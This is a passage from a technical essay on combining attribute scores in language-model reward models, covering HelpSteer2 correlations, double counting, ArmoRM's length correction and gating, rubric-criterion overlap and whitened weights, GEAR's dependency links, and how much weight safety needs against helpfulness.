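| Attribute | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

They attribute the first two changes to the stronger models that wrote the newer responses. When nearly every response is coherent, factual accuracy distinguishes helpful responses from unhelpful ones better than coherence does. The correlation for coherence therefore fell even though nobody had decided that coherence was a smaller part of helpfulness.

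The correlation of 0.943 is higher than it could be if annotators made independent errors on the two attributes. Kappa, which measures agreement between annotators, was about 0.79 for both. If it approximates the correlation between two annotators, the reliability of an average of three ratings is about (3 × 0.79) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92. Independent errors would then limit the correlation to about 0.92, even if true helpfulness and correctness always matched. Some errors must therefore affect both ratings. For example, an annotator who overlooks a false statement will overrate both correctness and helpfulness. This fits the Department's sign of double counting, because annotators seem to consider correctness when they rate helpfulness.

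To apply the test, a developer would compare two responses with the same helpfulness and coherence but different correctness. Whether the more correct one is better depends on what helpfulness means. If helpfulness means overall quality, it already includes the harm done by errors, so two equally helpful responses are equally good and correctness is redundant.

If helpfulness means giving users what they wanted, correctness may be a separate end. Suppose a user asks for a retirement speech, and two drafts would please the guests equally, but one contains an invented quotation from a famous engineer. The user may not mind, but a developer who doesn't want to spread falsehoods would still prefer the draft without it.

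Correctness usually matters because errors make a response less useful. A wrong train time is bad because the user misses the train, and the helpfulness rating should already reflect this. HelpSteer2's correctness scale also covers whether the response includes everything the prompt requires, which is hard to separate from helpfulness. The two attributes therefore probably overlap a lot, but accuracy can have some value that helpfulness leaves out.

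### How much the overlap adds to the score

Suppose one response scores one standard deviation (1.27 points) higher than another on correctness. Correctness has a weight of 0.80, so this adds 0.80 × 1.27 = 1.02 to goodness directly. The more correct response will also be more helpful, by 0.943 × 1.27 = 1.20 points on average. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.65, so this adds another 0.78, for a total of about 1.79.

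The same calculation for the other attributes gives:

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Added directly | Added through expected helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.02 | 0.78 | 1.79 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Complexity | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Coherence adds more through helpfulness than through its own term. The table leaves out any correlation between correctness and coherence, which would add to both totals.

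The additional 0.78 for correctness is justified if correctness and helpfulness are separate ends, because the response is then better in two ways. But if correctness is only a means to helpfulness, the improvement is worth 0.78, and goodness rises by more than twice that.

Double counting matters most when a developer adds an attribute that overlaps less with helpfulness. Suppose the developer adds safety with a weight of 0.80, so that one point of safety offsets one point of correctness. A response with one more point of correctness will also have about 0.94 more points of helpfulness on average, so its score rises by 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.94 = 1.41. If correctness is only a means to helpfulness, a point of safety therefore offsets just over half a point of correctness instead of the full point the developer intended.

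### Why the weights are hard to determine

Overlap also makes weights hard to estimate from data. If helpfulness and correctness were always equal, weights of 0.65 and 0.80 would give every response the same total as weights of 1.00 and 0.45. Both pairs would predict equally well, so no data could show which was right.

The helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 come close to this. Based on the published correlation and standard deviations, their sum has a standard deviation of 2.50, while their difference has one of only 0.43. Moving a weight of 0.35 from correctness to helpfulness changes the total by 0.35 times the difference, and this change has a standard deviation of 0.15. The two attributes' combined contribution to goodness has a standard deviation of 1.81, so moving the weight would reorder few responses.

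In an ordinary regression on two attributes with correlation r, the uncertainty of each weight is 1 ÷ √(1 − r²) times as large as it would be if the attributes were uncorrelated. At r = 0.943 it is 3.0 times as large, so an analyst would need about nine times as much data for the same precision. At the 2023 correlation of 0.853 it is 1.9 times as large.

HelpSteer2 searched for weights on RewardBench instead of fitting a regression, but a search has the same difficulty if many pairs of weights perform almost equally well. This may partly explain why the larger reward model seems to have a much lower weight for helpfulness. It can't be the whole explanation, because the weight for correctness didn't rise to compensate.

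The weights become important when training produces responses whose helpfulness and correctness differ. Suppose one response tells users what they want to hear and gets 4 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, while another is accurate but unwelcome and gets 1 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness. With weights of 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.80 for correctness, the accurate response scores higher, 3.85 to 3.40. With weights of 1.00 and 0.45, the other response scores higher, 4.45 to 2.80. To find out which weights are right, a developer needs people's judgements of responses like these, but such responses are rare in the original data.

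### ArmoRM's length correction

Some developers try to remove a correlation from the scores themselves. The ArmoRM team, Wang and colleagues, found that most of the reward model's 19 attributes were highly correlated with verbosity. ArmoRM sets its weights separately for each prompt and doesn't allow negative ones, so the total would have inherited a bias towards long responses. The team therefore adjusted each attribute score rᵢ before adding:

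r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity score

They chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. Rank correlation compares the order of the responses on two scales and ignores the size of the differences.

If gᵢ is the weight of attribute i for a given prompt, the total reward is

R = (g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + …) − (g₁λ₁ + g₂λ₂ + …) × verbosity score

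The correction therefore gives verbosity a negative weight. The team calculated the penalties from correlations, without asking anyone how much a shorter response is worth.

The size of such a penalty can depend a lot on the dataset, as the HelpSteer correlations show. For an ordinary correlation, the λ that removes it equals the correlation times the attribute's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of verbosity. For helpfulness, λ is 0.27 in the 2023 dataset and 0.10 in the 2024 dataset. If a developer applied the 2023 penalty to the 2024 responses, the adjusted helpfulness score would have a correlation of about −0.10 with verbosity and would slightly favour short responses. Similarly, a zero correlation on UltraFeedback doesn't guarantee a zero correlation on the responses of a model in training.

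Removing the correlation is also different from removing double counting. Longer responses may get higher helpfulness ratings because raters mistake padding for quality, or because the extra text contains something the user needs. The correction penalises length in both cases.

For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and a user asks for a cake recipe. A complete recipe gets 4 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity, so its adjusted helpfulness is 4 − 1.8 = 2.2. A shorter recipe that omits the oven temperature gets 3 and 1, so its adjusted helpfulness is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The incomplete recipe ranks higher, even though the rater found it less helpful. Two attributes that both measure overall quality will also still overlap after the correction, because they have much more in common than length.

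ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a conventional Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size. That comparison doesn't show whether the length correction helped, because ArmoRM also differs in its attributes and in how it sets the weights.

### Overlapping criteria in rubrics

Language models now write many rubrics, and they often produce several criteria for the same quality. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that filters out such criteria while building the rubric. A language model proposes criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones. One filter discards any criterion that favours a weak model's responses over a strong model's, and another discards any that substantially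 overlaps with an existing criterion. The process stops after a set number of rejections, 15 in the main experiments. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult response pairs, the method increased the average number of criteria per rubric from 7.4 to about 20.

With GPT-4o as the judge and equal weights, these rubrics identified the better response in 70.0% of JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o was correct on 55.6% without a rubric and 66.8% with a rubric written in one step from the prompt and sample responses. The gain over the simpler rubric could come from the narrower criteria or either filter, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of removing overlap.

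*Rubricon* (2026) also checks for overlap as it extends a rubric. It adds criteria from rejected drafts only if they are not redundant. It also generates deliberately bad responses and adds a criterion for any relevant defect that the rubric doesn't already cover.

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue against removing all overlap. They have a language model write criteria from the viewpoints of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, then pool the results and delete only criteria with identical wording. They reason that if several roles independently suggest similar criteria, the agreement may show that the quality is important.

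When a language model merged similar criteria and removed conflicting ones, accuracy fell for all five judges tested, by 5 to 15 points on the benchmark RewardBench-2 and by 8 to 14.6 points on JudgeBench. The smallest judge, Qwen2.5-3B, dropped from 51.2% to 46.2% on RewardBench-2. But some of the loss may come from removing the conflicting criteria, or from mistakes by the model that did the merging.

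In one of their own examples, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. One criterion gives 3 points for acknowledging that it is impractical to cover every company and setting limits. Another gives 3 points for acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible. A response can therefore earn 6 of the rubric's 25 points, or 24%, by explaining that it will cover only part of the list. It is hard to imagine a response that meets the first criterion but not the second, so the two fail the double-counting test. Because they are worded differently, deleting criteria with identical wording would not remove the overlap.

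Agreement between roles may still be a reason for a higher weight, but the number of repetitions is an arbitrary way to set it. If Fu and colleagues added a second linguist, language quality would count for more even though users' preferences hadn't changed. A fairer test of merging would add the weights of the merged criteria, to keep their importance while removing the duplicate wording.

The benchmarks also can't show whether a rubric counts a quality too often. Each JudgeBench pair contains one correct response and one with subtle errors, so a rubric that counts accuracy three times may score well on JudgeBench and still give accuracy more weight than people want in everyday conversations.

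### Weights based on correlations

Instead of deleting overlapping criteria, a developer can reduce their weights, one of several alternatives to equal weights that Fan and colleagues list. Shen and colleagues justify this with an upper bound on the probability that a rubric picks the wrong response. If there are m equally accurate criteria, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the bound depends on the effective number of criteria:

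m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the errors of 20 criteria have a correlation of 0.3, the criteria count as only about 3 criteria with uncorrelated errors (20 ÷ 6.7). Fu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. For Qwen2.5-3B on RewardBench-2, accuracy rose only from 40.3% to 43.9% when one generic evaluator wrote criteria five times instead of once, but it reached 51.2% with five different roles.

Shen and colleagues calculate what they call whitened weights, using the formula

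w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) × 1

Here Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the criteria's scores, and 1 is a column of ones. The method converts the scores into uncorrelated ones with equal spread, gives each the same weight, and works out what this means for the original criteria. It needs no preference labels. They compared it with equal weights and with weights chosen by a language model:

| Judge | Benchmark | Equal weights | Language model's weights | Whitened weights |
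|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | PPE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | PPE | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

On JudgeBench with GPT-4o, whitened weights judged only about three more of the 350 pairs correctly than the language model's weights did. The PPE result is stronger evidence, because PPE includes about 10,200 human preferences and the gain is more than 100 pairs. Whitening also seemed to reduce the harm from adding too many criteria. When the process continued until 20 rejections instead of 15, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell by 3.7 points with equal weights but only 0.2 with whitened weights.

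The advantage carried over to training. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities. It scored 82.8% after training on the reward with whitened weights, 81.3% with equal weights and 80.6% with the language model's weights.

Whitening reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it. If three criteria have equal variance and only the first two are correlated, with correlation ρ, the formula gives each of those two a weight of 1 ÷ √(1 + ρ) and the third a weight of 1. As the first two become exact duplicates, their weights approach 0.71 each, so together they count 1.41 times as much as the third. Using Σ^(−1) instead of Σ^(−1/2) would give them 0.5 each, so their shared quality would count once.

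The method can also lower the weights of accurate criteria, because it calculates weights from correlations between scores, whereas the theoretical bound concerns correlated errors. Accurate criteria have correlated scores even when their errors are independent, since they all tend to favor the better response. Suppose two criteria each identify the better response 90% of the time, with independent errors. Their judgments have a correlation of 0.64, so the formula would give each a weight of 0.78, while a third criterion that is no better than chance would keep a weight of 1.

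The formula also doesn't help with criteria that are redundant but negatively correlated, such as the link and the full reference. If their correlation were −0.5, it would raise their weights to 1.41 each, although a reader who has one hardly needs the other.

The Department suggests a method that relies on judgement instead of correlations. When there are many attributes, analysts can group related ones and set weights within each group, then between groups. In the NASDAQ rubric, the two criteria about the scope of the request would form one group with a total weight of 3, or 1.5 each. A response that sets limits would then earn 3 of 22 points, or 14%, instead of 24%. The judge would still assess this quality twice, which reduces the effect of a single wrong verdict, but the response would no longer get double credit for it.

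## Does the worth of one attribute depend on the level of another?

Even when attributes measure separate qualities, a weighted sum can misrepresent their combined worth. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of a trifle, a layered dessert whose enjoyment depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge. Because more custard improves a dry trifle but spoils a soggy one, a weighted sum of the three amounts generally won't rank trifles as a diner would.

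Attributes of a response can combine in a similar way, in which case they aren't preferentially independent.

### Verbosity and correctness

Suppose a student asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One response gives only the answer, 5,050. Another also explains that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, such as 1 and 100 or 2 and 99. Most students would prefer the longer response because they can use the method again.

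Now suppose both responses give 5,000, and the longer one explains that each of the 50 pairs adds up to 100. The explanation makes the longer response worse, because it makes the wrong answer more convincing and teaches a wrong method. Verbosity is therefore not preferentially independent of correctness for this student.

To get both comparisons right, a weighted sum would need a weight for verbosity that changes with correctness, for example

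weight of verbosity = 0.2 × correctness − 0.4

This weight on verbosity is 0.4 when correctness is 4 and −0.4 when correctness is 0, and it changes sign at 2. Multiplying it by the verbosity score gives a correctness × verbosity term, which no additive value function can include.

Some readers don't reverse their preference this way. A teacher may prefer the longer response even when it is wrong, because the working shows where the error is. The reversal is most likely for readers who can't check the answer. HelpSteer2's annotators sometimes couldn't, and Wang and colleagues gave them a box to tick if they were unable to verify key information.

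Correctness and verbosity fail the test if correctness means only the absence of errors, but they may pass if it also includes completeness, as it does on HelpSteer2's scale. On that scale, if the student had asked for the method, the bare answer 5,050 would lose points for correctness, and the two correct responses would no longer be equal on that attribute. Verbosity would then cover only detail beyond what the prompt requires, which a reader may dislike whether the answer is right or wrong.

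The Department suggests merging two dependent attributes into one. Here the merged attribute could be the number of correct steps minus the number of wrong ones, counting the answer as a step. If each derivation has two steps besides the answer, the correct derivation scores 3, the correct bare answer 1, the wrong bare answer −1 and the wrong derivation −3, which matches the student's order. Merging works only if the new attribute is independent of the remaining ones.

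### Helpfulness and safety

Being more helpful makes a safe response better but an unsafe one worse. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret. Two safe responses decline and suggest talking to the partner, and the better one is more helpful because it also offers advice on how to begin. Two unsafe responses go along with the request. One remarks that spyware exists, and the other explains how to install and hide it. The second is worse because it gives the user more of what they wanted.

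This reversal assumes that helpfulness means completing the user's task, as it mostly does on HelpSteer2's scale. If it instead means overall good, the working spyware instructions get the lower rating. A higher helpfulness rating is then better at either level of safety, so the pair passes the test. But a weighted sum counts safety twice under this definition, because safety affects both attributes.

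The safety scale matters too. On HelpSteer2's pass-or-fail scale, both unsafe responses fail, so they count as equally unsafe. A finer scale would give the working instructions a lower score than the vague remark, so comparing them would no longer hold safety fixed. If the scale captured all the harm a response could do, two responses with the same safety score would be equally harmful, and there might be no reason to prefer the less helpful one.

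Two objectives can conflict even when the preference for one doesn't depend on the level of the other. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes "helpful" and "harmless" as contradictory objectives. Low price and high speed conflict in the same sense because few cars offer both, but a buyer may still want a lower price at every speed. A conflict limits which responses are possible, and a weighted sum can handle it. The spyware example is harder for a weighted sum because the preference changes direction.

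Yang and colleagues also describe "correct" and "informative" as dependent. They say the usual way to train on several objectives is to maximise a weighted sum with fixed, non-negative weights. In their own method, which doesn't need a sum, a second language model rewrites a response to improve it on objectives that the developer names in words.

### Coherence and complexity

Coherence and correctness both have positive weights in HelpSteer2's goodness score, but the value of coherence can depend on correctness. When someone asks how to tell an edible mushroom from a poisonous one, a clear response is better than a garbled one if the advice is right, but the garbled one may be better if the advice is wrong, because nobody can follow it. The score gives coherence the same weight in both cases. On a harmless topic, such as the plot of a film, a clear response may be better even when it is wrong,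 since the reader can see what to correct.

The worth of detail can also depend on complexity. If a response explains an irregular heartbeat in specialist vocabulary, most patients would want a longer version that defines the terms, but a short version may be enough if it uses everyday words.

### Verbosity has a best level in the middle

A linear weighted sum can misrepresent verbosity, even if verbosity is independent of every other attribute, because the best level may be a moderate one. NVIDIA's *nemotron 4 340b reward*, a catalogue page for the larger HelpSteer2 reward model, suggests labelling unrated responses with the top score for helpfulness but a moderate 2 for verbosity.

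Suppose a user values the five levels of verbosity, from 0 to 4, at 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. An additive value function can represent these values, but a linear weighted sum can't.

The weight that fits best then depends on which responses are in the data. If all five levels are equally common, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0, even though the user cares a lot about length. If the data contain only levels 0 to 2, the slope is +2, and if they contain only levels 2 to 4, it is −2. The RewardBench search gave both HelpSteer2 reward models negative verbosity weights. This may therefore mean that many of the benchmark's worse responses were too long, rather than that shorter is always better.

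The Department describes a similar case, a project with a target completion date. Options that deliver on time score well, slightly late ones score lower, and very late ones score zero. A developer could likewise replace the verbosity score with its closeness to the best level, such as 2 − |verbosity − 2|, which gives 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 for levels 0 to 4. The new score is highest at the best level, though the steps between levels may still be the wrong size.

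### What a user's verbosity setting means

If users can control verbosity, the developer has to decide what the setting means. In SteerLM it is a target level, so a user can ask for a moderate 2. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) also uses HelpSteer2's five attributes as target levels. It rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and tests how well language models can steer towards different combinations of levels.

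Some combinations of attribute scores may be impossible to reach. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking SteerLM for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. If no summary that short can be that helpful, SteerLM's output is hard to predict.

Their alternative, Directional Preference Alignment, asks the user for a direction instead of a target. The user chooses two numbers, v₁ and v₂, whose squares add up to 1, and the reward is

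R = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

with both scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The direction (1, 0) asks for helpfulness alone. With (0.8, −0.6), each extra point of verbosity has to bring at least 0.75 points of helpfulness to be worthwhile. The setting is therefore an exchange rate, which is the same for short and long responses.

A fixed exchange rate can still lead to a moderate length if extra text adds less and less helpfulness. Here is an invented example:

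| Response | Verbosity | Helpfulness | R with (1, 0) | R with (0.95, −0.31) | R with (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 20 | 50 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| One paragraph | 40 | 70 | 70.0 | 54.1 | 32.0 |
| One page | 60 | 80 | 80.0 | 57.4 | 28.0 |
| Several pages | 80 | 84 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 19.2 |

The best response is several pages long with the first direction, one page with the second and one paragraph with the third. A linear penalty on verbosity is therefore less of a problem when the helpfulness score already falls for responses that are too short. But the user can't predict how long the response will be for a given direction, because its length depends on how quickly the gains in helpfulness shrink as responses to that prompt get longer.

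During training, the team used only values of v₂ between −0.71 and 0. They reasoned that helpfulness and verbosity are positively correlated, so rewarding helpfulness already lengthens responses. The model therefore never learned to reward length for its own sake, though a parent might want a longer bedtime story.

To train the model, they sampled five directions for each prompt, generated 16 responses for each direction, and kept the response with the highest R. They then trained the model to write such a response when its instructions included that direction. On 2,000 test prompts, their version of Mistral-7B achieved better combinations of helpfulness and verbosity than versions trained with SteerLM or DPO, as scored by their own reward model. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it beat SteerLM but did about as well as DPO. They suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo favor different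 responses.

A third kind of setting gives only a direction, with no target level or exchange rate. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) steer a language model by changing its internal state as it writes, without retraining it. They point out that HelpSteer's verbosity scale describes length, not quality, so they had to choose which way to steer. They chose more helpfulness, more coherence and less verbosity. For a rival method, MAT-STEER, which learns from rated responses, they reversed the verbosity scale so that less verbose responses were the positive examples.

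They tested the methods on 500 prompts with Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4o rated the responses on HelpSteer's scales:

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MAT-STEER | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

ORBIT made responses slightly shorter without making them less helpful, while MAT-STEER made them longer despite the reversed scale. The average verbosity without steering was above 2, so steering towards brevity moved it closer to a moderate level. Steering a response already at 1 towards brevity would move it further from that level.

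The HelpSteer2 reward models have no user setting, so their weight on verbosity is the same for everyone.

### Dependence on the prompt

The worth of an attribute can also change from prompt to prompt. A question about the boiling point of water calls for a short answer, while a request for a wedding speech calls for a long one. This doesn't violate preferential independence if, for each prompt, the worth of verbosity is the same whatever the response's other qualities. Let x be the prompt and aᵢ the response's score on attribute i. The value of a response may then be

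w₁(x)a₁ + w₂(x)a₂ + … + wₙ(x)aₙ

The weights vary with the prompt, but every response to the same prompt gets the same weights. In the example of the numbers from 1 to 100, the worth of detail changes with correctness even though the prompt stays the same.

Data from many prompts can make the worth of one attribute seem to depend on another attribute when it depends on the prompt instead. Suppose a model usually answers correctly when a prompt calls for detail and often fails when a prompt calls for brevity. Across all prompts, detail will seem to be worth more in correct responses, even if correctness doesn't change its worth for any single prompt. A developer can avoid this mistake by comparing responses to the same prompt.

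### How ArmoRM changes its weights

ArmoRM, the 2024 reward model with 19 attributes, sets different weights for each prompt. Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid. They wanted safety to have a large weight when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe response, and a smaller one when a user needs help with mathematics. ArmoRM calculates its reward in four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3 8B, reads the prompt and then the response.
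2. A small neural network called the gate takes the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt and returns 19 weights. None is negative, and they add up to 1.
3. A separate layer takes the internal state at the end of the response and predicts the 19 attribute scores, which ArmoRM then corrects for length.
4. ArmoRM multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

The team trained the gate on ten datasets of choices between two responses, keeping the rest of the model fixed. The gate learned the weights that best predicted those choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

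Suppose the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and safety a weight of 0.8 for the question about reading a partner's messages, and that these are the only two attributes:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on talking to the partner | 0.3 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Vague remark that spyware exists | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Working spyware instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The large weight on safety puts the safe response first. But the working instructions still score higher than the vague remark, even though they are worse. Reducing the weight on helpfulness to zero would only make their scores equal. A negative weight would rank them correctly, but it would also penalise useful advice in safe responses, and the gate can't produce one.

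The gate can vary an attribute's weight by prompt but not by the levels of other attributes, because it uses only the prompt. All responses to one prompt get the same weights, so the reward for that prompt is still a linear weighted sum. Some dependence between attributes may still enter through the scores themselves, since several of ArmoRM's attributes are overall quality ratings, and a rater may have lowered those for working spyware instructions.

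In 2024, ArmoRM's lead on RewardBench over the Bradley–Terry model with the same base came mainly from two categories, Chat Hard and Reasoning:

| Category | ArmoRM | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |

ArmoRM scored almost as high as the 340B HelpSteer2 model, which has more than 40 times as many parameters and scored 89.3 by the same measure. The improvements in safety and reasoning are what one would expect if different prompts need different weights, but the attribute ratings could also explain them, and there are no results for fixed weights to separate the two explanations.

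Newer models soon overtook ArmoRM. As of October 2024, *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* averaged 94.1 over the four main categories, according to its model card, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM.

### Dependencies among rubric criteria

Criteria in a rubric can depend on one another too. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a normal potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L. One criterion rewards explaining that the level is normal, and another rewards concluding that low potassium is probably not the main cause of the symptoms. If a response wrongly calls the level low but still reaches the right conclusion, a weighted sum gives it full credit for the conclusion, even though its explanation supports the opposite conclusion.

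They call this false credit. Their method, GEAR, reduces it with a graph in which a link runs from one criterion, the parent, to another that depends on it, the child. A language model draws the graph from the prompt and the rubric before training, so the graph is the same for every response to that prompt. GEAR has three types of link:

| Type of link | Parent | Child | Share of the child's credit that remains if the parent is not met |
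|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help | 60% |
| Strong prerequisite | Explains that the potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 20% |
| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy (a penalty) | 0% |

The judge estimates the probability that the response meets each criterion. Let p₁ be this probability for the parent, p₂ the probability for the child, and λ the share in the last column. If the parent has no parents of its own, GEAR replaces p₂ with

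q₂ = p₂ × [p₁ + (1 − p₁)λ]

If a child has several parents, GEAR multiplies by one such factor for each parent. As usual, it then weights the adjusted probabilities as the rubric specifies and adds them up.

Suppose the two potassium criteria have equal weights, and the judge gives the mistaken response 0.1 for the explanation and 0.9 for the conclusion. A weighted sum gives a total of (0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.50. GEAR reduces the credit for the conclusion to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25, so the total is about 0.18. If the explanation also gets 0.9, the GEAR total is 0.86, close to the weighted sum of 0.90.

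With one parent and one child, whose shares of the total weight are w₁ and w₂, GEAR's reward is

R = w₁p₁ + λw₂p₂ + (1 − λ)w₂p₁p₂

This has the same form as the multiplicative utility function for two complementary attributes. For the potassium criteria, it is 0.5p₁ + 0.1p₂ + 0.4p₁p₂. Unlike a weighted sum, GEAR therefore favours a policy that meets both criteria in the same response over one that meets each equally often but in different responses.

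Lv and colleagues trained two language models with different ways of combining the same criteria. They averaged the results over three benchmarks, which cover medical conversations, writing and legal reasoning:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit at all without the parent | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Condition written into the child criterion, then a weighted sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
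| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Withholding all credit did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because if the judge is wrong about one parent, all its children lose credit. Writing the condition into the child criterion, which resembles the Department's merging remedy, achieved more than half of GEAR's improvement for both models. When the team rearranged the links at random, the medical benchmark score fell slightly below that of a weighted sum, so the benefit seems to come from the actual dependencies rather than from discounting credit in general.

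The benchmark scores are based on rubrics, so they are only indirect evidence that people would prefer the responses. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, people chose the GEAR-trained model's response in 72.9% of the non-tied pairs, but they were judging how well the responses fitted the rubric, not whether an expert would find them accurate.

In 300 cases that people had labelled, GEAR reduced false credit by about 88%, but it also removed 35% of the justified credit. In the pregnancy example, if the judge checks whether the response mentions the pregnancy, a response that overlooks it and recommends the unsafe drug escapes the penalty. The parent should instead be whether the patient is pregnant.

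A link in GEAR can reduce a criterion's worth but can't change its sign, so a single criterion for detail can't represent the student's preferences about derivations. A rubric could instead give 3 points for detail under one criterion and subtract 6 under another, with a link that activates the penalty only if the answer is wrong. Detail would then be worth 3 points in a correct response and −3 in a wrong one.

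GEAR has no link for alternatives, such as a source's URL and its full reference, where having one makes the other less valuable. It also depends on the language model finding the right links. Two people checked 180 of the links and, after settling their disagreements, judged 91.7% valid, but they didn't check for dependencies the language model had missed. GEAR still gives the false credit in full wherever a link is missing.

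## Can more helpfulness make up for less safety?

A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another. If helpfulness and safety have equal weights, a response that scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for safety ties with one that scores 2 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. The Department for Communities and Local Government tells analysts to decide whether such trade-offs are acceptable before they choose how to combine scores. It says most public decisions allow them, except perhaps where ethical issues are central.

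Compensation is different from preferential independence. Someone may always prefer the more helpful of two equally safe responses, and the safer of two equally helpful ones, yet refuse to give up any safety for more helpfulness. Their preferences are independent but don't allow compensation. In the trifle example, extra custard can make up for a little less jelly, even though the preferences aren't independent.

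A developer who doesn't want helpfulness to make up for a lack of safety can give safety a large weight or strict priority, transform the scores before adding them, or set a minimum safety level.

### A large weight

Suppose annotators score helpfulness and safety in whole points from 0 to 4, and the reward is helpfulness + w × safety. A gain in helpfulness can add at most 4 to the reward, and losing one point of safety subtracts w. If w is more than 4, no gain in helpfulness can make up for the loss. With w = 5, responses rank by safety, and helpfulness only breaks ties. The 25 possible pairs of scores give the totals 0 to 24, one each, like two-digit numbers in base 5 with safety as the first digit.

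A similar calculation works for HelpSteer2's goodness score, which has a maximum of 7.6. If a pass on safety added 8 points, every response that passed would rank above every response that failed.

All the conditions for a linear weighted sum still hold when safety has a large weight. In principle, more helpfulness can make up for less safety, but the range of helpfulness scores is too small for this to happen between two finished responses.

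More helpfulness can still make up for less safety between policies, because PPO maximises the average reward. With w = 5, a 1% chance of losing one point of safety lowers the average reward by 0.05, so a policy that takes this risk still scores higher if it is more than 0.05 points more helpful on average. With a larger weight, more helpfulness is needed to offset the same risk, but for any finite weight, a gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small enough risk.

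Reward models also predict decimals, so two responses may differ in safety by much less than a point. With w = 5, a response that is 0.5 points less safe loses 2.5 points, and 3 extra points of helpfulness more than make up for that. The weight has to be at least 40 for safety to come first even when the difference is only 0.1.

But a weight that large also multiplies the reward model's errors. Suppose two responses are equally safe and one is 2 points more helpful. If the errors in their predicted safety scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the less helpful response will sometimes get the higher total:

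| Safety weight | Safety difference that no gain in helpfulness can outweigh | Chance that the less helpful response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | Almost 0% |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 17% |
| 40 | 0.1 points | 45% |

With a weight of 40, the choice between these two responses is close to a coin toss.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority for safety, helpfulness affects the ranking of two responses only if they are equally safe. This is also called lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and compare the second only if the first letters match.

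Strict priority satisfies mutual preferential independence. The highest-priority attribute on which two responses differ determines which is preferred, so if the responses are equal on an attribute, changing the level they share can't change the preference.

On continuous scales, however, strict priority for safety fails the Archimedean condition, because no number of steps in helpfulness adds up to even a tiny step in safety. This means no weighted sum can represent strict priority. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and safety has any weight w of 1 or more, a response that is 2 ÷ w points less safe and 4 points more helpful loses 2 points and gains 4, so its total is higher even though strict priority ranks it lower.

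A more complicated formula can't represent a strict priority for safety over helpfulness either, if safety is measured on a continuous scale. The formula would have to give each level of safety its own range of totals, from the least helpful response at that level to the most helpful, and no two ranges could overlap. Each range would then contain a fraction that no other range contains. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so no such formula exists.

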